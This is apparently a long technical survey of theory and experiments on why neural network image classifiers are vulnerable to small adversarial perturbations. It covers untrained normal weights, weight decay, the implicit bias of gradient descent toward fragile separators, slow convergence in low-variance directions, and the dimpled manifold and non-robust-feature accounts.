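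Whether a slope of 0.69 is dangerous depends on the score. If the slope stayed constant, a perturbation of length about 0.43 would cancel a score of 0.3, and one of length about 14 would cancel a score of 10. By comparison, an input whose 784 coordinates are all about 1 in size has a length of 28. Melamed and colleagues argue that scores stay small because the slope of the loss falls exponentially as the score rises. In any realistic number of steps, the lowest score among the training examples can reach at most the order of log² d, which is much less than √d when d is large. At d = 784, log² d is still larger than √d (44 versus 28). In practice, training slows much earlier, since at a score of 10 the slope of the loss is already below one part in 20,000.

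### One direction that works for every input

To prove that the predicted class can change, Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation from the untrained weights. They add up the vectors ŵᵢ of all neurons with a negative uᵢ and subtract the ŵᵢ of all neurons with a positive uᵢ to get a vector v. The perturbation is αv for an input with a positive score and −αv for an input with a negative score, where α is some positive number.

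Suppose the score is positive. Adding αv changes the signal into neuron i by αŵᵢ·v, which has two parts. The first comes from the neuron's own vector. Its size is about αℓ/d, and its sign is opposite to that of uᵢ. The second comes from overlap with the other neurons' vectors. Its size is about α√(ℓm)/d, and its sign is random. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, the first part outweighs the second in every neuron. Adding αv then strengthens the signal into every neuron that lowers the score and weakens the signal into every neuron that raises it.

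Let k₋ be the number of active neurons with a negative uᵢ. With a suitable α, these neurons alone lower the score by 2N(x₀), which takes it from N(x₀) to −N(x₀) or below. The perturbation has a length of at most

8√2 × N(x₀) × (m/k₋) × √(d/ℓ).

Its direction is the same for every input in P, apart from the sign, so an attacker who knows v can use it on any image. The gradient would not work in this proof because it includes only the neurons that are active at x₀, and a step along it might activate others that push the score back up.

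The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which is very restrictive. With natural logarithms and d = 784, a network with three hidden neurons needs 567 normal directions and one with four needs 906. Only 752 are available, so the theorem covers at most three hidden neurons. A network with 100 hidden neurons would need more than 64,000 normal directions. Even for ImageNet-sized inputs of 150,528 numbers, the limit is about 200 neurons.

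The guaranteed perturbation isn't small at these dimensions either. With three neurons, its length is at most 17 times the score if k₋ is 2 and at most 35 times if k₋ is 1. If k₋ is 0, the theorem gives no bound. For a score of 1, these bounds are comparable to the length of the input. The probability guarantee is also weaker, at about 82%. The existence proof therefore covers far less than the gradient bound, which holds for any number of neurons.

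Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their method, which is plausible. In a wide network with d = 784, a step of length 1 perpendicular to the subspace changes the signal into a typical neuron by about 0.036. At initialisation, an input of length 28 produces signals of about 1. A short step should therefore switch very few neurons and leave the slope almost unchanged. But this rough argument only covers the starting weights, and training could leave many neurons close to their switching points.

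### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The upper bound is proportional to β, so one remedy is to start with smaller weights. With β = 1/(d√2), the normal gradient is at most 1/√d. For d = 784, the initial weights are then about 40 times smaller than usual, and the normal gradient is at most 0.036. In the example above, its typical value drops from 0.69 to about 0.017.

The other remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With a step size of η, every training step then also multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ. Inside P, the gradient of the loss can counteract this shrinkage, but nothing counteracts it in the normal directions. After T steps, ŵᵢ has shrunk by a factor of

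(1 − ηλ)^T.

The result is the same as if the normal weights had started out smaller by that factor. To bring the normal gradient below 1/√d, the factor has to fall to 1/√(2d), which is about 1/40 for d = 784. This takes about 37,000 steps if ηλ is 0.0001, the value in one of Melamed and colleagues' small experiments (step size 0.02, penalty 0.005). With a penalty ten times stronger, it would take about 3,700 steps.

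The experiments with smaller starting weights used two datasets with 784 coordinates: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST images projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. The networks had three layers, and the first layer's starting weights were divided by various factors. The attacks used projected gradient descent on 200 random points. Some could move a point only within the data's subspace, some only perpendicular to it, and some in any direction.

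With smaller starting weights, both normal and unrestricted attacks had to be longer to succeed, while the length of attacks inside the subspace hardly changed. The theory predicts this because the starting scale determines the leftover normal weights, while training largely determines the rest. However, the flat subspace that the theory assumes was created by projecting the images onto 32 directions. This removes real variation that a classifier of the original images could use, since even 86 directions capture only 90% of the variance of MNIST.

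Melamed and colleagues drew the decision boundary in smaller demonstrations. They placed seven points on a line in a plane and trained all layers of a two-layer network, then of a five-layer network. With standard settings, the boundary was close to the data in the direction perpendicular to the line. Dividing the initial weights by three or adding weight decay moved it much further away, and in the five-layer network it became almost perpendicular to the line.

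In a regression experiment by He and colleagues, with three-dimensional data in a five-dimensional space, stronger weight decay made the network more stable in the normal directions but raised both its training loss and its test loss.

In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) prove that weight decay reduces sensitivity to off-data perturbations in networks with many trained layers but no ReLU, where the whole network is a product of matrices. The networks reconstruct signals in an unknown subspace from incomplete measurements. Gradient descent first reduces the reconstruction error quickly. Weight decay then shrinks the network's response to input directions absent from the training data, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

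Laus and colleagues also compare the errors from noisy measurements with and without weight decay. For signals of 200 numbers, 100 measurements and a five-dimensional subspace, noise with standard deviation σ causes an error of about 2.2σ with weight decay and at least about 11.5σ without it, ignoring constant factors and the remaining training error. For ReLU networks, their only evidence is an experiment on data from three subspaces, in which weight decay also improved robustness to noise.

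### Normal directions that help to separate the classes

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover normal weights matter only because training starts from large weights and stops early. They rely on a theorem implying that, if training continues forever, the normal weights become negligible relative to the total size of the weights. But this happens because the total grows without limit while the normal weights stay the same size.

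The objection is therefore correct in the limit, because scores keep growing and the attack has to grow with them. But it matters little for real training runs. The slope of the loss falls exponentially as the scores grow, so raising them from 10 to 20 takes roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as many steps as reaching 10 did.

Haldar and colleagues instead study data in which the normal directions affect training. Their data form q clusters, each belonging to one class. Within a cluster, the points vary in r dimensions, apart from a little noise. Each cluster is also shifted by its own random vector, which has standard deviation τ in every coordinate. The data therefore lie near several parallel flat pieces, displaced from one another in the normal directions.

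These shifts identify the clusters, so they predict the class, and a network trained on the data uses them. Training to convergence leads to a maximum-margin solution, in which every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. The normal part of each weight vector is therefore essentially a weighted sum of the cluster shifts. To attack this network, Haldar and colleagues add up the normal shifts of all the clusters in one class and subtract those of the other class.

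Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained, and it does not depend on the starting weights. For classes with equal numbers of clusters, it guarantees successful attacks of at most the following sizes, up to constant factors:

| Attack | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal directions | r / (τ√(qℓ)) | r√(log 2ℓ) / (τℓ) |
| Tangent directions | √(r / (q(2 + τ²))) | (√r + τ√(log 2r)) / (2 + τ²) |

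The number of normal directions, ℓ, is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, and it appears only in the row for normal attacks. But τ cannot stay fixed as ℓ grows, because the proof requires τ² to be at most of order r/d. If τ² is of that order, the Euclidean bound for normal attacks becomes √(r/q) × √(d/ℓ), which levels off once most directions are normal. The maximum-norm bound keeps falling towards zero, because the same Euclidean length is spread over more coordinates.

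With r = 100, for example, increasing the ambient dimension from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the Euclidean bound by 5% and the maximum-norm bound by a factor of almost 9. The normal attacks that the theorem guarantees are no shorter in Euclidean length than the tangent ones. The theorem predicts that weakness in the normal directions grows with the ambient dimension mainly for attacks with a fixed limit per pixel.

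Like the existence proof of Melamed and colleagues, this theorem doesn't apply at realistic dimensions. The shifts have to be large enough to stand out from the noise but small compared with the distances between the cluster centres. Even with two clusters, the assumptions, with their stated constants, can all hold only if the intrinsic dimension is in the tens of billions.

Simulations at ordinary sizes agree with the predicted trends. Haldar and colleagues fixed r at 100, trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 points, and raised the ambient dimension. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to 10% changed as the theorem predicts, and the share of an unrestricted attack that lay in tangent directions decreased.

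They also tried both of the remedies above, which helped only slightly. One run started with weights a hundredth of their usual size. Another used weight decay of 0.1 over 500 steps with a step size of 0.1, which would have reduced any leftover weights to 0.7% of their starting values. The leftover weights were almost zero in both runs, but the networks were still vulnerable to attacks normal to the subspace. This is strong evidence that the normal weights in this simulation came from the data.

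The two results are therefore compatible. If the data have no extent in a normal direction, the sensitivity there is left over from initialisation, and weight decay removes it. If the classes differ slightly in that direction, training creates sensitivity there because the sensitivity helps separate them. The attack is also less clearly unnatural in this case, since it moves the input along a real difference between the classes, even if a person would not notice it.

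### Data that are only nearly flat

Real data usually vary a little in the normal directions, so the weights there get a weak training signal. He et al. prove that, in networks without ReLU, the time to learn these weights grows as 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the data in the normal directions. If σ is 0.01 and the standard deviation along the data is 1, the normal weights take about 10,000 times as long to learn. On any ordinary training schedule, they would stay close to their starting values.

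Adding noise in the normal directions is another possible remedy, because it trains the network to ignore them. But if the noise is too faint and training runs to convergence, the normal weights can end up larger than with no noise at all. In linear regression with n training examples and noise of standard deviation σ, the best-fitting normal weight is of the order of 1/(σ√n), because the fit picks up chance correlations between the noise and the labels. With 1,000 examples, that is about 0.3 for σ = 0.1 and about 3 for σ = 0.01.

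ReLU networks needed more data than this formula implies. In networks without ReLU, ten times as many examples reduce the squared response to normal perturbations by a factor of ten. In He and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks, the same increase reduced it by a factor of only about 2 to 3, depending on the depth and the codimension.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite experiments in which reducing the dimension of images with principal component analysis before training did not make classifiers robust. This suggests that empty normal directions, which the reduction removes, are not the main weakness of image classifiers. They attribute the remaining vulnerability to directions that the classifier needs but in which the data vary little and gradient descent converges slowly. They prove the slow convergence for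 logistic regression and for two-layer networks without ReLU.

### Deeper networks and curved manifolds

For deep ReLU networks, He et al. prove only upper bounds on how much the output can vary in the normal directions. The bounds grow with the initial size of the weights in those directions and with the product of the sizes of the later layers. These bounds do not show that an adversarial example exists.

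A lower bound on the gradient does follow from the same independence argument, however. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the signals entering the first layer's neurons. The normal gradient is the sum of the vectors ŵᵢ, each multiplied by the matching entry of g. At a point in P, g depends on the later layers and on the tangent weights, but not on any ŵᵢ. The normal gradient is therefore still a random vector, and with the same high probability its length is at least

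‖g‖ √(ℓ/(2d)).

In the two-layer network with fixed output weights, ‖g‖ is √(k/m), which recovers the original bound. The general version also holds if training adjusts the output weights or any number of later layers, as long as the first layer is fully connected and training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. Training can change ‖g‖, but it can't turn g to a direction that makes the random normal weights cancel. Both bounds concern only the gradient.

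Convolutional networks differ because their first layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. The filter's weights get a training signal from every patch of every image, and small patches of photographs vary in every direction that such a filter can detect, so hardly any part of the filter remains untrained. Later fully connected layers can still have untrained directions, which may be why grey borders made convolutional networks on MNIST easier to fool. Most of the border produces the same activations for every image, so the next fully connected layer cannot learn how to respond when those activations change.

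Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem, and no general proof seems to have appeared since. The flat theory covers some curved data, because it only requires that the data fit inside a flat subspace. For example, the 28-dimensional sphere in their experiment is curved, but it leaves hundreds of the 784 dimensions empty. For such data, ℓ counts only the directions orthogonal to the whole subspace, so it can be smaller than the manifold's codimension. In CIRCLES, the weights for the 499 extra coordinates stay untrained, but the radial direction gets a training signal because it lies in the plane of the circles.

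A manifold that curves through every dimension of the input space leaves no weight untrained, even if its codimension is high. For example, the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, which have codimension 1, span all 500 dimensions, so ℓ and the lower bound are both zero. The networks trained on them still had errors very close to the data.

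## Clustered and overlapping classes: why training settles on a fragile separator

When the data fill only a flat subspace, much of a network's fragility comes from weights that stay at their initial values. But training can also create fragile directions, even when the classes lie far apart and a robust network exists. Many different networks fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach certain kinds, a tendency called its implicit bias. This bias helps explain why large networks do well on new data, but it can also make them vulnerable to small perturbations.

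### Distant clusters with a nearby boundary

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) analysed data that form k clusters in d dimensions, where all the points in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, so any two are about √(2d) apart. Each point is its cluster's centre plus random noise, with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in every coordinate.

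Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 in each class, with hardly any noise. Each centre has length 100, and any two centres are 141 apart. One linear classifier has weights equal to the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative centres, divided by 10,000. Its score is 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative centre. But the weight vector has length 0.1, so a step of length 10 from any centre is enough to bring the score to zero. After that step, the point is still about 140 from the nearest centre of the other class.

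Frei and colleagues construct a far more robust network, with one ReLU neuron for each cluster. The neuron for the cluster with centre μ computes

max(0, 4μ·x/d − 2).

The neuron's output is 2 at its own centre and zero at all the others, where 4μ·x/d − 2 is negative. Near any data point, the score therefore depends on only one cluster direction. The score's slope there is 0.04, and no step shorter than 50 brings it to zero. Frei and colleagues prove that when the data include noise, changing the prediction takes a step longer than √d/8 for nearly all points, if d is large enough.

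Training finds a different solution. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training set has n examples, with n at least k ln² d, and the training loss falls below 1/n at some point, then with high probability the network converges to one that classifies nearly all new points correctly. But if each class has a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of length of order √(d/k) changes the prediction for nearly all of these points. As a fraction of the distance between clusters, this length is of order 1/√k.

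The perturbation points along the same sum of centres as the linear classifier's weights. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every input and every network that training could converge to, so a wider network or different starting weights would not help. An earlier theorem, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), covered only attacks on the training points, and only when there were fewer of them than dimensions.

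Gradient flow misses the robust network because it tends to keep the weights small relative to the training scores. Earlier work had shown that, once the loss is small enough, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of this problem: minimise the sum of squared weights while keeping every training score at 1 or more on the correct side. Frei and colleagues prove that networks at any of these points react to all k cluster directions at once, much like the linear classifier. Comparing the sizes of the weights gives some intuition for this. In the example with 100 clusters, two neurons are enough, one for the average of each class, and half the sum of their squared weights can be as low as 0.14. The same quantity is about 100 for the robust design, because every cluster has its own neuron and the thresholds count as weights too. The comparison is only an intuition, since the theorem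 covers all stationary points and not just the one with the smallest weights.

The assumptions are demanding. The number of clusters, multiplied by a term that grows with the noise σ and the overlap between centres, must stay below about d/10, where d is the number of dimensions. The 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions meet this condition when σ = 0.001, but when σ = 1, even ten orthogonal clusters need about 50 million dimensions.

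Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, after a finite number of training steps from small starting weights, every neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. Their proof requires the input dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. They also showed that training on cluster labels instead of the two class labels makes each neuron learn a single centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

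To test this on images, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one network on only the two groups and another on all ten classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group. The network trained on ten classes was more robust. The same was true when the task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones.

Haldar and colleagues doubt that the cluster theorem explains imperceptible attacks, because its perturbations are comparable in size to the features that define the classes. A comparison with a standard benchmark supports their doubt. With k = 10 clusters, 1/√k is 32% of an input's length, whereas RobustBench's Euclidean limit for CIFAR-10 is only about 4% of a typical image's length after subtracting the average colour. Reaching 4% would require more than 600 clusters. Photographs may well contain that many distinct kinds of object and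 view, but nobody has shown that these form nearly orthogonal clusters in pixel space.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clusters and the training method but changed the activation function. A neuron with weights w outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. The neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

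The exponent p affects what a neuron learns early in training. If the starting weights are very small, neurons change direction before they grow. Each neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the cluster centres that activate it, where each centre's weight is proportional to its cosine with the neuron raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres of its own class. With p = 1, the centres have equal weights, so the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2, the weights are in the same ratio as the cosines, so the neuron keeps its direction. With p = 3, the weights are proportional to 0.64 and 0.36, which favours the nearer centre more than the neuron's current direction does, so the neuron turns towards that centre.

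Min and Vidal scale the data so that every cluster centre has length 1 and clusters from opposite classes are √2 apart. A classifier built from the two class averages then fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, which is 0.32 for ten clusters. A classifier with one neuron per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations up to a length of about √2/2, or 0.71. In 2024 they conjectured, but did not prove, that training reaches the first classifier with ReLU and the second with p of 3 or somewhat more. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU part in a slightly different setting.

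Their experiments supported both parts. They trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with initial weights of about 10⁻⁷. With ReLU, all the neurons that contributed much to the score pointed along one of the two class averages. With p = 3, the neurons learned all ten centres, and the network was much more robust.

The benefit remained on real images, though not quite for the predicted reason. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 neurons to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Networks with a larger p were more robust to attacks on the pixels and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their neurons did not learn individual digits, and the same activation also helped in recognising each digit, a task with no hidden subclasses. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden features collapse less when p is large. In another test, they used a fixed pre-trained network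 to extract features from Caltech256 photographs and trained new networks to sort these features into ten arbitrary groups of classes. A larger p again improved accuracy and robustness.

A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other part of the conjecture for any p above 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They also tried simpler changes on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A four-layer ReLU network, a network with smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all remained fragile, while a network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness.

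The proof uses a squared-error loss and requires every neuron to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet this condition, although networks that started with such weights still became robust in the experiments. The starting weights must also be small, or leftover random weights create adversarial examples regardless of the activation function.

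### Overlapping classes and directions that train slowly

In the cluster theorem, training converges to a fragile network. Haldar and colleagues consider the opposite case, where training would eventually reach a robust separator but stops too early. They call a direction on-manifold if the data vary a lot along it, and off-manifold if the data vary little. In their example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, so a perfect classifier must also use a feature that varies much less, such as whether the animal has a beak.

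A dataset of four animals is enough to show the problem. Let x₁ be wing length relative to the average, and let x₂ be 1 for an animal with a beak and −1 for one without. A large bird is at (14, 1), a small bird at (−2, 1), a large insect at (2, −1) and a small insect at (−14, −1). The best linear boundary through the origin is x₂ = 0, which is at distance 1 from every animal.

Suppose we train a linear classifier with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the logistic loss, starting from zero weights. The average of x₁² is 100 and the average of x₂² is 1, so the loss initially curves 100 times as sharply in w₁ as in w₂. A problem with such unequal curvatures is called ill-conditioned. Gradient descent uses the same step size for both weights. In their proof, Haldar and colleagues keep the step size below the inverse of the largest curvature, which is about 0.04 here. Somewhat larger steps would also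 work in this example, because the logistic loss flattens as the scores grow. With a step size of 0.04, w₁ gets close to its later values within a few steps while w₂ has barely moved.

| Training steps | Animals classified correctly | Distance from the boundary to the nearest animal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 4 | (errors remain) |
| 30 | 4 of 4 | 0.13 |
| 55 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| about 500 | 4 of 4 | 0.9 |

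The classifier makes no errors after 26 steps, but at step 30 it still relies too much on wing length, and a perturbation of 0.13, mostly in x₂, is enough to cause a misclassification. If all the wing lengths were ten times as large, the same rule would require steps a hundredth of the size, and each stage would take about a hundred times as many steps.

Here the classifier gives too little weight to a direction along which the data hardly varies, whereas the tilted separator gives such a direction too much.

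Second-order optimisers avoid the problem by adjusting the step to the curvature in each direction. Newton's method, the standard example, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. For the four animals, its first step from zero sets w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which gives the best boundary.

In Haldar and colleagues' theorem for models without ReLU, the number of steps is proportional to (σ∥/σ⊥)², where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the within-class standard deviations in the on-manifold and off-manifold directions. If a fraction ν of the data overlaps on the manifold, the loss falls quickly to about ν log 2, then more slowly. With 1% overlap, the slow phase starts at a loss of only 0.007, so training can look finished long before the boundary has settled.

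The theorem's proof shows that this many steps are enough, but not that fewer would fail. The formula also leaves out the distance between the classes, even though a gap in x₂ also adds curvature and speeds up learning. Haldar and colleagues conclude that convergence takes infinitely long if σ⊥ is zero. In the four-animal example, σ⊥ is zero because all birds share one x₂ value and all insects share another, yet gradient descent came within 10% of the best margin in about 500 steps.

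The robustness lost to slow convergence is limited, because a direction is very slow to learn only if both the noise and the gap between the classes are small in it. When the gap is small, even the best boundary must pass close to the data. In the example with wings ten times as long, training is a hundred times slower, but the best margin is still 1 while the data spread over hundreds of units.

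### Longer training and second-order optimisers on images

If slow convergence causes fragility, networks should become more robust when ordinary training continues long after they have fitted the data. Haldar and colleagues tested this with small convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, although the loss was close to zero after about ten. They trained one set of networks with Adam, a common first-order optimiser, and another with Adam combined with KFAC, which approximates a second-order method but needs less computation. On CIFAR-10 they used only Adam, for 4,000 epochs.

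Measured robustness rose throughout training, and much faster with KFAC, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The table shows accuracy under maximum-norm attacks, alongside results from earlier work that Haldar and colleagues quote for comparison.

| Dataset and attack limit | Long ordinary training | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 80% (with KFAC) | 3.5% after ordinary training |
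| FashionMNIST, 0.3 | about 40% (with KFAC) | none quoted |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 60% (Adam only) | 0% after ordinary training, 47% after adversarial training |

These numbers are probably too high, especially for CIFAR-10. The attack was projected gradient descent with steps of 2/255 and no repeated attempts. Under the 8/255 limit it took only four steps, so a pixel could reach the limit only if it moved in the same direction every time.

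Very long training also makes gradient attacks less reliable, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the scores grow. Once the correct class's score leads by about 100, the computed slope can round to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow even if the decision boundary has not moved. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes such vanishing gradients as a known cause of failed attacks. Measured robustness could therefore rise with training time, and faster with a faster optimiser, without the model becoming more robust.

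A stronger attack would help distinguish the two explanations. As *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, a truly robust network should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger. AutoAttack would be a natural choice because it includes a method that needs no gradients. Until someone runs such a test on these networks, the experiments are weak evidence that ordinary training eventually produces robust image classifiers.

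Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, did not become more robust with longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, towards giving all training points the same margin. The result is slight evidence that vanishing gradients are not the whole explanation, because scores can grow in these networks too.

Second-order methods also learn misleading low-variance features faster, so they are not always the better choice. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) compared optimisers on images that contained both a digit and a noise pattern, one of which was misleading. Second-order methods did better than gradient descent on shifted test data when the digit was misleading, and worse when the noise pattern was.

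Haldar and colleagues also use ill-conditioning to explain why adversarial training works. The perturbed copies vary more than the original images in the low-variance directions, so gradient descent learns the weights in those directions faster. This explanation fits the four-animal example, where larger variation in x₂ would let w₂ grow faster, and it does not depend on the doubtful accuracy figures.

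### Class separation as evidence of robustness

The distance between classes limits how robust any classifier can be. Min and Vidal prove that when clusters are √2 apart and both classes have a fair share of them, no classifier can withstand perturbations of length √2/2 on nearly all of the data. The ReLU networks fall far short of this limit, even though they classify nearly every clean point correctly.

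Separating the classes more finely does not guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues construct a fragile network that distinguishes every cluster with a loss close to zero. Each neuron's weights are the centre of its own cluster plus the sum of all the centres in its class. In the example with 100 clusters, the correct cluster's score is twice that of any other, but a perturbation of about 20 is enough to change the predicted class, even though opposite clusters are 141 apart. Training on cluster labels gives a robust network only because gradient descent happens not to converge to this solution.

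## Image classifiers attacked along and across an estimated image manifold

The theorems about flat subspaces and clusters apply to data whose geometry we choose. For photographs, researchers have to estimate the manifold before they can compare attacks along it with attacks across it. Published comparisons disagree about which kind is stronger, largely because researchers estimated the manifold and limited the attacks in different ways.

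### A boundary that clings to the images

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, describes how a trained boundary might lie almost parallel to the image manifold. If the manifold is pictured as a flat sheet halfway up a box, with images of cats and guacamole scattered over it, the boundary passes slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole. Nearly everything above the sheet is then classified as "cat" and nearly everything below it as "guacamole". A more obvious boundary would consist of upright walls between the cat regions and the guacamole regions.

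In this model, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, which takes only a few passes through the data, the decision boundary moves from a random starting position to just beside the image manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, it bends around the training images until they are on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to thin metal under a hammer, with misclassified images driving it down where it starts above them and up where it starts below.

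Suppose the score near the sheet is g(x) + sz, where x is a position on the sheet, z is the height above it, and positive scores mean "cat". The boundary is then at height −g(x)/s, so a steeper slope s brings it closer to the images. The tilted separator x₁ + 10x₂ is the simplest case, with one image in each class.

The model explains why adversarial perturbations are so small, since an attack only has to cross a shallow dimple. It also explains why they look like noise, since the shortest path from a cat image to the label "guacamole" runs perpendicular to the image manifold rather than along it towards images of real guacamole.

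Why training should produce a steep slope is less clear. Shamir and colleagues argue that steepness makes training easier because the boundary doesn't have to bend as much. But at height zero the score is g(x) for any slope, so the network still has to learn the same pattern of cats and guacamole. Leftover initial weights and the implicit bias of gradient descent are more definite explanations.

Their small demonstrations used a network with 4,000 hidden neurons and data on a line in a square or on a plane in a cube. Plots of the boundary showed both phases. The boundary can't be plotted for CIFAR-10, so they measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier. The distance dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. Clinging would produce this curve, but so would a boundary that approached the images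 along the manifold.

### Splitting an attack with an autoencoder

Distinguishing these cases requires the tangent directions at each image. Shamir and colleagues estimated them with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that turns the code back into an image. If the code has k numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions. They encoded an image, changed one number in the code slightly, decoded the result and recorded how the decoded image changed. Repeating this for every number gave k directions, which span the estimated tangent space.

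They then ran two tests with Euclidean attacks. In the first, they attacked an image without restrictions and split the perturbation into a tangent part and a normal part. In the second, they confined the attack to either tangent or normal directions by removing the other part of the gradient before every step. The table shows the averages, with lengths in the last two columns relative to the unrestricted attack.

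| Dataset | Code size and ambient dimension | Whole length ÷ tangent part, for a random vector | Whole length ÷ tangent part, for the attack | Length of a tangent attack | Length of a normal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

Attacks along the estimated manifold had to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones, while attacks normal to it needed hardly any extra length. On CIFAR-10, for example, tangent attacks had an average length of 1.87, compared with about 0.30 for unrestricted attacks.

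The two tests are less independent than they look. If the score is nearly linear over such short distances, the length of a confined attack is inversely proportional to the size of the gradient's component in the allowed directions. The tangent attack should then be longer by exactly the factor in the fourth column, and the measured factors are close to that. The same argument applies to a third measurement, the share of the change in scores that the tangent part of an attack causes on its own (8% for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet). For a linear score, this share is the squared length of the tangent part divided by the squared length of the whole attack, or about 7%, 3% and 3%.

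All three measurements therefore mainly reflect how much of the gradient is tangent to the estimated manifold, which is close to the share for a random gradient. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the attack has a smaller tangent share than a random vector. Per direction, the MNIST network was about twice as sensitive along the estimated manifold as across it, and the other two networks were about equally sensitive both ways. Attacks in the normal directions are shorter mainly because there are many more normal directions to combine.

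A classifier that ignored changes normal to the manifold would have a purely tangent gradient and a ratio of 1. The measurements are good evidence that these networks respond to changes in normal directions, but weak evidence that training favors those directions.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is another concern. Shamir and colleagues computed the tangent space at the decoded image and used it at the original. They report average distances between the two images of 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these distances are many times the length of the attacks. (The squared errors they also report imply much smaller distances, but even those exceed the length of the attacks on these two datasets.) If the manifold curves over such distances, the estimated tangent space may differ from the true one at the original image.

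The example images add some support. When an attack changed an 8 into a 2, the tangent part darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8. When another changed a plane into a ship, the tangent part coloured the grass blue. The normal parts looked like noise. The tangent parts look meaningful partly because any projection onto a decoder's tangent space tends to look like a plausible change to an image, but they also moved the images towards the target class.

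### Learning from adversarial images with wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the features that networks learn, without mentioning a manifold. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still correlates after the worst perturbation within the allowed limit. They claim that photographs contain many useful features that are not robust, and that networks learn these features because they help classify new images.

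Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed within each class. The first, x₁, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, averages 0.03 and −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of x₁ identifies the class 84% of the time, and the sign of x₂ 99.9% of the time. But a change of only 0.06 moves x₂ from one class's average to the other's. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which is 1 for x₁ and 300 for x₂.

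In this example, the fragile feature, x₂, is also a low-variance direction of the data. But it is a feature only because it still varies a little with the label. If the data lay on a perfectly flat sheet, height above the sheet would carry no information about the class, although a network could still be sensitive to it.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the perturbed image with that class. Almost the whole resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

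| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

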